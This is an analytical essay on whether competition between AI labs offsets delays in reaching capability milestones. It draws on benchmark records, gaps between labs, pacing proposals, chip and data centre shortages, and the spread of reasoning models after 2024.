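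The announced six-week delay at the start of the project could delay its end by more or less than six weeks. Amodei wrote in a footnote that smaller-scale research would continue and make up some of the delay, though far from all of it. But Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capability work to security, alignment and related projects, and had already moved dozens more indefinitely, which could lengthen the delay.

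### Whether the frontier is steadier than the labs

If competition offsets delays at individual labs, the best available model should improve more steadily than any one lab's models. The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a rough test of this. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into this score to compare models that were tested on different benchmarks.

The lead on the index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and a leader typically kept its place for about seven weeks. Anthropic set no record from June 2024 to February 2026, but the frontier still rose by about 26 points during those 20 months, or 1.3 points a month.

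Part of this contrast would appear even if labs had no planned dates to miss. The frontier is a record, so it can't fall, and any lab's release can raise it. Under the normal model used earlier, the date when the first of five independent labs reaches a given level varies about two thirds as much as the date for a single lab.

The frontier can also advance steadily while every lab runs late. Suppose every lab planned to gain 20 points a year and a shared shortage held them all to 15. The frontier would rise in an almost straight line, but each lab would take a third longer than planned to reach any given score. Detecting this delay would require comparing the frontier with the labs' plans, which they seldom publish in terms of capability.

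Anthropic's absence from the records is weak evidence that its own projects ran late, because a lab can meet every date on its plan and still set no record if a rival is slightly ahead. But luck alone doesn't explain such a long absence very well. At the average pace, the lead would have changed about 12 times in those 20 months. If five equally good labs took the lead at random, a lab picked in advance would have had about a 3% chance of not taking the lead in any of the 12 changes. The chance that this would happen to at least one of the five is about 15%.

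The way Epoch combines benchmarks probably explains part of the absence. thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3* discusses an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam, in which Claude models consistently scored well below OpenAI's on Epoch's index until Mythos moved narrowly ahead. thezvi attributes the lower scores to particular weaknesses of Claude models on the benchmarks in the index. A different choice of benchmarks could have given Anthropic more records with the same models.

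A lab may also finish a model without releasing it. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* reports that Anthropic had planned to release Claude 3.5 Opus in 2024 but withdrew the date. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* sets out two accounts of what happened. SemiAnalysis claimed that the model was finished and performed well, and that Anthropic was using it to improve a smaller, cheaper one. Bloomberg reported that the timetable had slipped, at a time when journalists also reported disappointment at OpenAI and Google over recent large training runs. If SemiAnalysis was right, the project may have been close to schedule even though it looked abandoned from outside.

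In April 2026, Anthropic published results that put its Mythos model ahead on 17 of 18 benchmarks, but refused to release the model generally. Holding back a finished model delays the frontier if the frontier means the best model that everyone can use, but not if it means the best capability that any lab has reached.

### What the gaps between labs imply

The gaps between labs are a more direct measure of the benefit of competition, because it doesn't require estimating the correlation between labs' delays first. A delay that hits every lab equally doesn't change the gap between the first and second labs, so the gap reflects only differences specific to individual labs, which are the ones competition can offset.

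Suppose that five labs have the same prospects and that their finishing dates vary around a common average because of normally distributed private delays with a standard deviation of σ months. On average, the first lab then finishes 1.163σ ahead of the common average and the second finishes 0.495σ ahead of it. This gives:

average gap between first and second = (1.163 − 0.495)σ = 0.668σ

first finisher's lead over the average lab = 1.163σ ≈ 1.7 × the average gap

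An average gap of three months implies that σ is about 4.5 months and that the first finisher beats the average lab by about five months. This is this reference's own estimate and not a published figure. The multiplier depends on how many labs are really in the race:

| Number of comparable labs | Lead over the average lab, as a multiple of the gap | Lead if the average gap is three months |
|---|---|---|
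| 3 | 1.0 | 3.0 months |
| 4 | 1.4 | 4.2 months |
| 5 | 1.7 | 5.2 months |
| 10 | 2.9 | 8.6 months |

The multiplier rises with the number of labs because the top two labs in a large group tend to finish close together, even when the whole group is widely spread. Counting ten labs when only three are competitive would nearly triple the estimate.

A single observed gap is of little use for the estimate, which requires an average over many milestones. If the average gap is three months, about one race in ten will have a gap of more than six and a half months, and another one in ten a gap of less than two weeks.

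A lead of about five months offsets a smaller share of the delay on longer projects. With a slippage factor of 1.5, a project planned for six months finishes three months late, and the lead offsets the whole delay. A 12-month project finishes six months late, and the lead offsets 87% of the delay. A 24-month project takes 36 months, as in the earlier example, and the lead offsets only 43% of the delay. The first success then comes after about 31 months. With the earlier spread of finishing times (s = 0.4), a lead this small would imply a correlation of nearly 0.9.

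This comparison assumes that the gap stays at three months however long the project lasts. If private delays simply accumulated, a project with four times as many stages would produce gaps about twice as large, and competition would save more time on distant milestones. But a lab that is behind can narrow the gap by learning from those ahead. The leading labs are still close together after years of competition, which suggests that their private delays do not simply accumulate.

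### Checking the estimate

The three-month figure comes from Amodei's essay, where he wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". He was arguing that a six-week delay is a considerable sacrifice, and small gaps support that argument, so his remark is not neutral evidence.

"Rarely more than" also describes an unusually large gap rather than the average one. If the second lab is more than three months behind only one time in ten, the average gap is about 1.4 months. The first finisher's lead over the average of five labs then falls to 2.4 months, and in the 24-month example, competition would offset only a fifth of the delay.

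Epoch's records suggest a figure between these two. By the time a different lab takes the lead, it has at least matched the old record, so the gap at that level is no longer than the time the old leader spent in front. A typical gap of at most seven weeks implies a lead of no more than about three and a half months over the average of five labs. But small differences on the index may come from measurement error, and when error changes which lab appears to lead, the gaps look shorter than they are.

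The labs further back provide another check. If the average gap is three months, the five labs would typically be spread over about ten months, with the third lab about five months behind the first and the fourth about seven. If the average gap is 1.4 months, they would be spread over about five months.

Statements by xAI and Meta fit the wider spread somewhat better. On 24 September 2026, Musk expected to match Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-6 in two to three months. GPT-6 had come out that month, so this implied a lag of about three to four months. On 10 November, he predicted that Grok 5 would surpass Claude Opus 5.5 in another two to three months, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). This goal was similar to the first, since Anthropic described Opus 5.5 as comparable to its Fable 5.1 on most work. It was still two to three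 months away after nearly seven weeks, so the real lag was probably longer than his forecasts implied.

Avocado's results put Meta between four and 12 months behind Google in March 2026. By 12 October, Meta claimed to have caught up. The Straits Times' *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg as writing that Meta's new model, Muse Wonder, "brings us to the frontier". If the company's own claim is right, a lab can close a gap of many months in about half a year, and the gap at any one moment is a poor guide to which lab will reach the next milestone first.

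Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag further behind. Chinese labs make most of the best ones. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A ten-month lag would be normal for the last of five equal labs if the average gap were three months, but unusually long if it were 1.4 months.

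However, the Chinese labs may be behind because they have less access to advanced chips, and a lag that comes from fewer resources would persist from one milestone to the next. Treating it as a random delay specific to one lab would exaggerate how much time competition saves, as counting labs with longer plans did in the earlier example.

The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad looks like the most striking evidence of small gaps between labs. OpenAI announced on 19 July that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard, and Google DeepMind announced the same for its model two days later. Both models had solved five of the six problems. With a gap of two days, the formula would give the first lab a lead of less than four days over the average lab.

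But the results came so close together because of the date of the contest. No model could solve the 2025 problems before they were set. Either model might have been good enough months earlier, and a third lab that reached the same level in August would have had to wait for the next year's contest. Google DeepMind had narrowly missed the gold standard in July 2024, so it could have reached that level anywhere from days to most of a year before or after OpenAI. The announcements don't narrow that range.

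These checks put the first finisher's lead over the average lab at about two to five months. The low estimate relies on the leaders' own statements and an index with measurement error, and the high estimate relies partly on labs that may be behind for lasting reasons.

### Why copying makes the estimate too low

The estimate measures how far the first lab finishes ahead of its rivals, but we want to know how much earlier it finishes than a typical lab would have finished alone. These two gaps are equal only if labs learn nothing from each other.

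In the earlier example of two labs with three-stage projects, immediate copying brought the first success forward from 18 months to 11. The other lab could copy the final stage at once, so the gap between the labs was zero. The formula would therefore put the time saved by competition at zero, when it was seven months.

Copying can both shrink the gap between labs and bring the first success forward, so the benefit of competition is larger than the estimate. How much larger depends on how quickly labs copy.

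A lab can license a rival's model without learning the technical secrets behind it. In early 2026, while Meta's Avocado model was late, leaders of the company's AI division discussed licensing Google's Gemini for Meta's products. A licence would have put a strong model in those products at once, but Meta would not have learned from it how to build a better one.

In distillation, a lab trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Amodei said in October 2026 that he did not regard this as a serious commercial threat, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026). He was more worried that the copy would acquire dangerous abilities without the safeguards. If he is right about the commercial threat, distillation alone does not bring rivals level with the leader, and the estimate has a smaller error than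 it would if anyone could copy a frontier model cheaply.

Labs also protect their methods. In its report on Mythos, Anthropic attributed the model's jump in capabilities to human research but did not publish the details because it considered them "research-sensitive". A discovery that stays secret for six months produces a larger gap between labs than one that leaks in six weeks, so the gap can change with secrecy even if private delays stay the same.

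METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If every lab speeds up as much, the same gap in capability between two labs will amount to half as many months. Competition would then save fewer months than in the past, although the remaining work would also take less time.

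### Deliberate delay

When a lab chooses to pause, it delays only its own work, and rivals can make up for the delay only if they are close enough behind. If the leading lab pauses, the first success is delayed by the length of the pause or by that lab's lead over the second lab, whichever is shorter. For example, a six-week pause delays the first success by four weeks if the second lab is four weeks behind, and by the full six if it is three months behind. A pause at a lab that would not have been first does not change the date.

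For five labs with an average gap of three months, a six-week pause by the leader would delay the first success by about five weeks on average. With an average gap of 1.4 months, the delay would be about four weeks. Competition therefore offsets only one or two weeks of a pause this short. It offsets much more of a long pause, because the delay can never exceed the leader's head start over the next lab.

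Anthropic held back Mythos for four months, longer than the average gap in either case. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches reports. In his November essay, which thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he claimed more broadly that Anthropic had often sacrificed revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Rivals had time to catch up in publicly available models, but selected partners had access to Mythos from April, so Anthropic could still learn from its use.

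Unlike a delay at one lab, a joint pause stops all the labs together, so it delays the first finisher by the full length of the pause. Adding more labs that follow the same rule doesn't shorten that delay. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that labs in the United States and other democratic countries coordinate their pace, with some international coordination to follow. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese government called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

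Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed an open letter asking the government to support the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. They did not set a date for slowing down. A forecaster should therefore treat a joint pause as a possible shared delay of uncertain length, not as part of any lab's present plan.

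A law could impose such a delay without relying on each lab's goodwill. Amodei wants Congress to make frontier labs wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to help develop later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. If a milestone is three generations of models away, the law would delay every lab it covers by at most six to nine months, and by less if other research fills the time. Anthropic's own rule would delay only Anthropic, by up to six weeks over three generations, and a rival could reach the milestone first in that time.

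The proposed law would cover only labs at or near the frontier, so a lab further behind could keep working at full speed until it caught up. It would not cover Chinese labs at all. If they are six to 12 months behind, they could not make up for a single 90-day wait, but three such waits might use up most of the American lead. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly for this reason.

thezvi thinks that the United States has more room than Amodei allows, because catching up with the frontier is easier than pushing it forward. Chinese labs' progress depends partly on copying American methods and models. If American labs stopped, the Chinese labs would soon have less to copy, and their present lag would be a poor guide to how long they would need to take the lead.

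## Shared limits on computing power

All the leading American labs depend on one company, TSMC, to manufacture their AI chips, so a failure there would delay them all at once. But the shortages of 2024 to 2026 affected which labs got computing power first more than they delayed the largest data centres. Although many building projects ran late, the largest sites kept growing at close to their earlier pace.

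### From the chip factory to the power line

Training a frontier model takes at least tens of thousands of specialised chips, along with memory, servers, a building and a great deal of electricity. The number of suppliers varies greatly between steps in the supply chain.

| Step | Main suppliers | Who depends on them |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the chips | ASML | Every leading lab, through the chipmakers |
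| Manufacturing and packaging | TSMC for nearly all leading American designs | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | The same labs |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon | Differs by lab |
| Buildings | Many developers and cloud companies | Differs by site |
| Electricity | Local grids, a few makers of turbines and transformers | Differs by site, but the equipment makers serve everyone |

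Packaging joins a processor to stacks of fast memory on a common base, and an AI chip is useless without it. TSMC packages Nvidia's chips and those that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so a stoppage there would affect all of them.

The labs differ more in whose chip designs they use. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google and Amazon for most of the rest, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI notes that Meta, xAI and Microsoft mainly use Nvidia chips. Google has its own TPUs, and Amazon has its own Trainium chips. OpenAI runs its models largely in Microsoft's and Oracle's data centres, so it depends heavily on Nvidia. Anthropic uses Amazon's data centres and rents computing power from xAI, so it has access to at least two designs.

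Memory was in short supply in 2026. An analyst at the research firm Omdia, quoted in TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed*, said that memory costs had risen about fivefold since early 2025 and storage costs about threefold. He also said that AI data centres were crowding makers of consumer products out of the market. The AI industry could therefore keep growing faster than memory production as long as it could outbid makers of phones and laptops.

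Money helps less with electricity, because a grid connection or a generator can take years to arrive. Some companies tried to avoid waiting for the grid by generating power on site, but the jet engines they wanted were also scarce. Engines ordered in 2025 were due between 2028 and 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. Builders also lacked electricians and pipe fitters.

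### The Blackwell delay of 2024

Nvidia announced Blackwell, a new generation of AI chips, in March 2024. That August, it told Microsoft that the most advanced models would be late, according to a report in The Information cited by Wong (2024) in *Nvidia’s upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more*. A design flaw caused the delay. Wu and King (2024) wrote in *Nvidia chip delays risk eroding its AI edge* that Nvidia was reworking one version of the chip.

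At least three labs were waiting for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Google had ordered more than 400,000 of them and Meta had placed a $10 billion order, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia delays Blackwell GPUs impacting hyperscaler data center plans*. Microsoft had expected to have 55,000 to 65,000 ready for OpenAI by the first quarter of 2025. The reported delay of three months or more would move deliveries to early 2025. A large cluster usually takes another three months to start up, so the customers' plans for the first quarter were no longer realistic.

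Nvidia reported $11 billion of Blackwell sales for the quarter that ended in January 2025, so the delay was probably closer to three months than to a year.

Google was the least exposed of the three because it trains its Gemini models on TPUs. By Epoch AI's measure, the computing capacity of Google's campus in New Albany, Ohio, doubled between September 2024 and June 2025, from about 54,000 to 110,000 H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia's older H100 chips that would do the same work). Google's large Blackwell order suggests that its cloud customers wanted Nvidia's chips even though its own models didn't need them. But the TPUs protected Google only from a fault in Nvidia's design, and would not have helped if the problem had been at TSMC.

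A lab with a separate supply of computing power reduces the delay to the first success but doesn't remove it. Suppose five labs are equally good and their private delays produce an average gap of three months between first and second, the higher figure from the previous section. A three-month delay that affects all five delays the first success by three months. If one lab avoids it, the first success comes about 2.1 months later on average, and if two avoid it, about 1.4 months later. Much of the delay remains because the labs that avoid it often would not have finished first.

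Even labs that depended on Nvidia could keep working with its older chips. xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, grew from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents between September 2024 and February 2025, and was the largest site while xAI's rivals waited for Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. A three-month delay in new chips therefore probably set progress back by less than three months.

### DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei chips

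A delay at the Chinese company DeepSeek had a much narrower effect. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese officials encouraged it to replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's Ascend processors. While training its next model, R2, DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems and couldn't complete a successful run even with Huawei engineers on site, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*.

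DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference (running a finished model). insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) notes that the Financial Times based this account on three unnamed people, so the details are uncertain.

No American lab had to wait for Huawei, so in a worldwide race this was a private delay. Among Chinese labs it could easily become a shared one, since others may face the same official pressure and American limits on chip exports. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If every Chinese lab had to train on Huawei's Ascend chips, having more Chinese labs would add little to the chance of an early success.

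### How many data centres run late

In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 American data centres that developers planned to complete that year, with a total power demand of 16 gigawatts. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the firm expected 30 to 50% of them to slip into 2027 or later. In 2025, 26% of planned data centres did not open on time. Sightline attributed the delays to power constraints, local opposition and shortages of grid equipment.

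Some of its other figures suggest even more delay. Sims reports in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* that only about 5 of the 16 GW were under construction, and that a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. If nobody had begun building the other 11 GW by February, more than two thirds of the planned capacity would not be finished by the end of the year. Either Sightline expected some very fast construction or its count missed work that had already started.

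The energy analysts at Currence published a similar forecast in July. However, their figures, repeated in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026), all match Sightline's: 30 to 50%, 16 GW, and 5 GW under construction. So it is safer to treat the two forecasts as one piece of evidence.

SynMax, a company that analyses satellite images, looked for signs of progress such as cleared land and foundations, then compared them with permits, public statements and interviews. It found that about 40% of American AI data centres due in 2026 were at risk of missing their dates by more than three months. OpenAI, Oracle and the developer SB Energy all said their projects were on schedule.

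Whether one site in Shackelford County, Texas, is far behind schedule depends on which deadline is used. Tom's Hardware gives the second half of 2026 as the delivery date for the entire ten-building campus, and in early April SynMax could see building work on only one of six cleared plots. Measured against that date, the campus would be very late. But Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) gives late 2026 as the handover date for the first building and the end of 2028 as the completion date for the site. Its satellite image from mid-April shows workers roofing that first building. SynMax thought 2027 was a more realistic date for this building, so it may still be late, but by months rather than years.

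Local opposition grew into a major obstacle during 2026. Several organisations count the projects it stops:

| Organisation | Period in 2026 | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | First quarter | 75 blocked or delayed | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Second quarter | 45 blocked or delayed | $68 billion |
| Relae | Third quarter | 16 stopped | $64 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | Third quarter | Cancelled, number not given | About $130 billion |
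| RegLayer | Year to October | 47 delayed, withdrawn or blocked | Not given |

The figures come from PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion*, TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026), Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), and Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs*.

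These counts are hard to combine. Heatmap's value for the third quarter is twice Relae's, although only about 60% of projects disclose their cost. RegLayer's total is lower than Data Center Watch's count for the first quarter alone because RegLayer looked only at the largest projects. The trend is also less clear than the headlines suggest. Relae's count more than doubled from seven a year earlier, but Data Center Watch's fell between the first and second quarters.

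A cancelled proposal doesn't necessarily delay a lab. Developers announce far more projects than they can build, and analysts at Bernstein considered only about 35% of the planned American capacity credible. Proposals are also most likely to fail early, before construction. Projects that local governments rejected in 2026 would mostly have opened in later years, so the rejections can't explain much of the delay in 2026. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reports that American construction starts continue to rise despite delays and cancellations.

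### The largest sites kept growing

Epoch AI tracks IT power, the capacity available to chips and servers, excluding cooling. The record for a single site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, rising from 237 megawatts (MW) in August 2024 to 946 MW in June 2026. By late November 2026, xAI's Colossus 2 had reached 1,246 MW. Epoch's trend line, extended to that date, gives about 1,380 MW, so the record was only about six weeks behind the trend.

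The overall record can stay steady even if individual sites are often late. If five sites each have a 40% chance of being late and their delays are independent, the chance that all five are late is about 1%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 3%.

Trouble at any one site also has little effect on the record for a single site's computing capacity. Sites belonging to five different companies held that record between August 2024 and May 2026. In late November, the second-largest site, Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, had 1,037 MW. Without Colossus 2, the largest site, the record would have been 17% lower, a difference of less than three months of growth at the usual pace.

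Epoch's older forecasts allow a more direct test. In November 2025, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), it estimated when five sites would reach 1 GW of facility power, which includes cooling. Its later figures are for IT power. The default conversion in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is to multiply by 1.2 for companies such as Amazon and Google and by 1.4 for most others. This gives approximate dates for comparison:

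| Site | Main user | Forecast date for 1 GW | Estimated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | xAI, Anthropic | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | March 2026, borderline | Not reached by late November |
| Prometheus | Meta | May 2026 | Not reached by late November |
| Abilene | OpenAI | July 2026 | By early November 2026 |

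All five sites missed their forecast dates. The first to reach 1 GW did so in March 2026, two months after the earliest forecast date but in the same month as the middle one. It was roughly eight months ahead of the third site. Competition between builders therefore made up for the delays when measured against the middle forecast, but not against the earliest.

The comparison is rough. Epoch expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, and its dates for most sites to be within six months. Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus had between about 760 and 950 MW of facility power by this conversion, so either could have already passed 1 GW. Epoch also based its forecasts on permits, disclosures and construction progress, so they may have differed from the companies' internal plans.

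Construction times vary so much that a few fast builders can make a large difference. In 2025 Epoch found that data centers take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach 1 GW from the start of construction. The one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2. The site probably took at most about 15 months, a slippage factor of no more than about 1.3, and was still among the first to finish.

Epoch AI dates the start of construction from visible land clearing or permits. If a building has a roof but there is no other evidence of when it opened, Epoch assumes fitting it out takes 150 days, and allows more time if cooling or power equipment is missing. Satellite images and permits appear only occasionally, so differences of a month or two between sites mean little.

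### Who gets the scarce chips

How a shortage affects the first success depends on whether it reduces every lab's computing power or leaves some labs with plenty and others with too little.

For example, suppose that five labs have 100,000 chips each and would all finish a project in 24 months. As in one of the earlier economic examples, speed grows with the square root of the number of chips. Leaving out luck, the results are:

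| What happens to the chips | Lab with the most chips | Typical lab |
|---|---|---|
| Every lab loses 20% | 27 months | 27 months |
| One lab keeps all its chips and the other four lose 25% each | 24 months | 28 months |
| One lab loses half its chips to a rival | 20 months | 24 months |

The total supply is 20% lower in both of the first two cases. The first success is three months late if the labs share the shortage equally, but on time if one lab avoids it. In the last case, the total supply doesn't change, but the first success comes four months early because one lab has more chips than before. The argument for pooling resources is based on the same reasoning. In practice, the lab with the most chips may not have the best methods, so a shortage at the others still removes some chances of an early success.

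Moving chips from one lab to another slows the first and speeds up the second, which makes their delays negatively correlated. Hiring away a rival's researchers has the same effect. A fall in the total supply of chips tends to delay both labs, which pushes the correlation in the positive direction.

AI labs have made several large transfers of computing power. Epoch's data now list Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which xAI built for its own models, and as one of the users of Colossus 2. xAI therefore gave up computing power while its Grok 5 model was late, though there is no evidence that this caused the delay.

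OpenAI abandoned a plan to expand its site in Abilene, Texas, and chose to put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took over an adjacent 900 MW site from the same developer. Contracts can also make it easier for labs to move. Anthropic can leave a $45 billion agreement with the cloud company Nscale if Nscale misses financing or delivery deadlines, according to Hindustan Times.

Financing also affects which labs get computing power, because a lab whose partners have plenty of cash can keep building when a rival's partners can't borrow. By October 2026, investors had become less willing to lend to young cloud companies. SB Energy, which is building a site for OpenAI in Milam County, Texas, needed $174 billion to meet its commitments and had not yet completed a data centre. In August, however, Epoch had concluded from a study of Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the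 immediate limit on computing power at the frontier.

Chips are of little use to another lab, however, unless it has powered buildings to put them in. If every lab is waiting for electricity, spare chips will sit in storage. A lab that cancels its contract with a late supplier doesn't create capacity either, and it then has to compete for space elsewhere.

On balance, the evidence from 2024 to 2026 suggests that some buyers got computing power ahead of others, rather than that a shortage delayed everyone equally. The record for the largest site stayed close to its trend, rivals took over one another's capacity, and AI companies obtained memory at other industries' expense. The Blackwell fault was an exception, but it was brief, and Google had an alternative.

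However, as with the capability index, a steady record can hide a delay that all the leaders share, because it doesn't show how fast the sites would have grown if memory, power and TSMC's capacity had been plentiful.

Growth in record power capacity could slow over the next few years. The three sites that Epoch expects to set records in 2028 would have only about half the capacity that the trend predicts. When Epoch fitted a separate line to the projected sites, the record doubled about every 20 months instead of every ten. Epoch considers this weak evidence of a slowdown because the line rests on five projects. Unusually fast builders might still start and finish another large site before the end of 2028.

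If the slower pace did set in, a milestone that needed a site with four times the power of today's largest would have to wait about 40 months instead of 20. More labs would not help unless one could build faster than the current leaders. More efficient chips would shorten the wait, though they too have to come from TSMC. The record for computing capacity has doubled about every seven months, faster than the record for power, because each new generation of chips does more work with the same electricity.

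## Shared methods and shared data

The leading labs all build large language models and train them in much the same way. If that method stops producing improvements, every lab that relies on it gets stuck, including any new one. Something close to this happened in late 2024, when three leading labs reportedly got less than they had hoped from larger training runs. The best models kept improving because OpenAI already had a second method, and several rivals had their own versions of it within about five months.

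### The pretraining slowdown of 2024

Until 2024, labs improved models mainly by pretraining larger ones with more data and computing power. The gains had followed regular trends, known as scaling laws, and labs based their plans on these trends continuing. If such a trend weakens, every lab that counted on it gets a weaker model than planned and needs more time to reach its target.

Bloomberg described trouble of this kind at three labs on 13 November 2024, in an article that NDTV republished. In September, OpenAI had finished a first round of training for a large model known internally as Orion. Two people familiar with the matter said it did poorly on coding questions unlike those in its training data. It was also a smaller advance on OpenAI's existing models than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3.5. Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus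 did better than its predecessor, but by less than it should have, given its size and cost.

Hu and Tong (2024), in *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, reported similar delays and gave several causes. Labs had used up the easily accessible data, power shortages had hindered training, and runs on many chips were prone to hardware failures. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start Safe Superintelligence (SSI), told them that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

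They also noted that researchers may not know how good a model is until the end of a run that can last months. This makes it riskier for labs to use the same method. By the time one lab discovers that its larger model is disappointing, its rivals may have nearly finished the same experiment, so they can't learn from its mistake.

Most of this came from unnamed people, and Google said it was pleased with Gemini's progress. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index suggest that progress slowed but did not stop. According to Epoch AI, the top score for a model without reasoning training rose from 132.7 points in September 2024 to 137.6 in February 2025, when OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5. That is about one point a month, compared with 1.3 for the frontier as a whole over the 20 months to February 2026. Both scores are uncertain, and the true gain could have been anywhere from about one point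 to 11.

Labs also kept pursuing larger models. The pretraining run that Anthropic postponed to January 2027 is for its next generation of models, and the Chinese company Z.AI designed its next flagship with roughly 3 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

### How reasoning models spread

Two months before these reports, OpenAI had released a way around the problem, o1-preview. It was the first of the reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. These models are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards them when the chain ends in a correct answer. They can also use more computing power on harder questions, so they can improve without being larger.

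| Model | Lab | Release | Months after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | September 2024 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | December 2024 | 3 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 5 |

Catching up took slightly longer than these gaps suggest. Understanding AI found Google's first version not quite as good as o1, and Google released an improved one in January.

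Rivals could move this fast because they could add reasoning to models they already had. Understanding AI pointed out that Google's model, judging by its name, is a modified version of the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training. A method that required a new pretraining run would have taken longer to spread.

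Some of the rivals may not have been copying. Hu and Tong reported in November 2024 that Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind were already working on their own versions, and outsiders don't know when each lab began. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that news of a breakthrough can be enough to speed up rivals, because they then know the effort will pay off. For example, a small academic team using limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

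DeepSeek then published much more than the news. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which the company later expanded, sets out the method in enough detail for others to try it. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and a program gives each a reward for being correct and in the right format. A compiler can test computer code, and a maths answer can be compared with the known result. Training then makes the better answers more likely, according to how far each one is above or below the average of its group:

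advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. This training requires no human examples of reasoning. It alone raised the accuracy of an early version, called R1-Zero, on a difficult American mathematics contest from 15.6% to 77.9%.

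DeepSeek also reported that R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. To address this, it put the final R1 through several further stages, one of which used about 800,000 examples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). DeepSeek published settings such as the learning rate and the number of training steps, and let anyone download R1 and several smaller models trained on R1's outputs. A rival still had to build its own training system and find out what worked on its own models, but it could skip many failed experiments.

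Progress sped up in the same period. Epoch AI found that its index began to rise faster in 2024, roughly coinciding with the rise of reasoning models and labs' growing focus on reinforcement learning.

The episode supports both sides of the argument about competition. Several labs ran into the same obstacle at about the same time, as we would expect if their delays were correlated, but only one had to find a way around it. Suppose five labs are stuck, and each would need 15 months on average to find a solution alone. If their searches are independent and unpredictable, the first lab succeeds after three months on average. If the others can copy its solution within four months, they wait at most about seven months on average, instead of 15.

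OpenAI was developing both Orion and o1, so the same lab had the problem and the solution. Some of the variety that helped was therefore inside a single lab and would not show up in a count of labs. After the solution spread, reinforcement learning became part of the labs' common method, so an obstacle in reinforcement learning could delay them together again.

### How alike the labs are now

Nearly all modern language models use the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google developed scaling laws and reasoning models. The best-known labs no longer publish full descriptions of their models, so outsiders can compare architectures in detail mainly for open-weight models.

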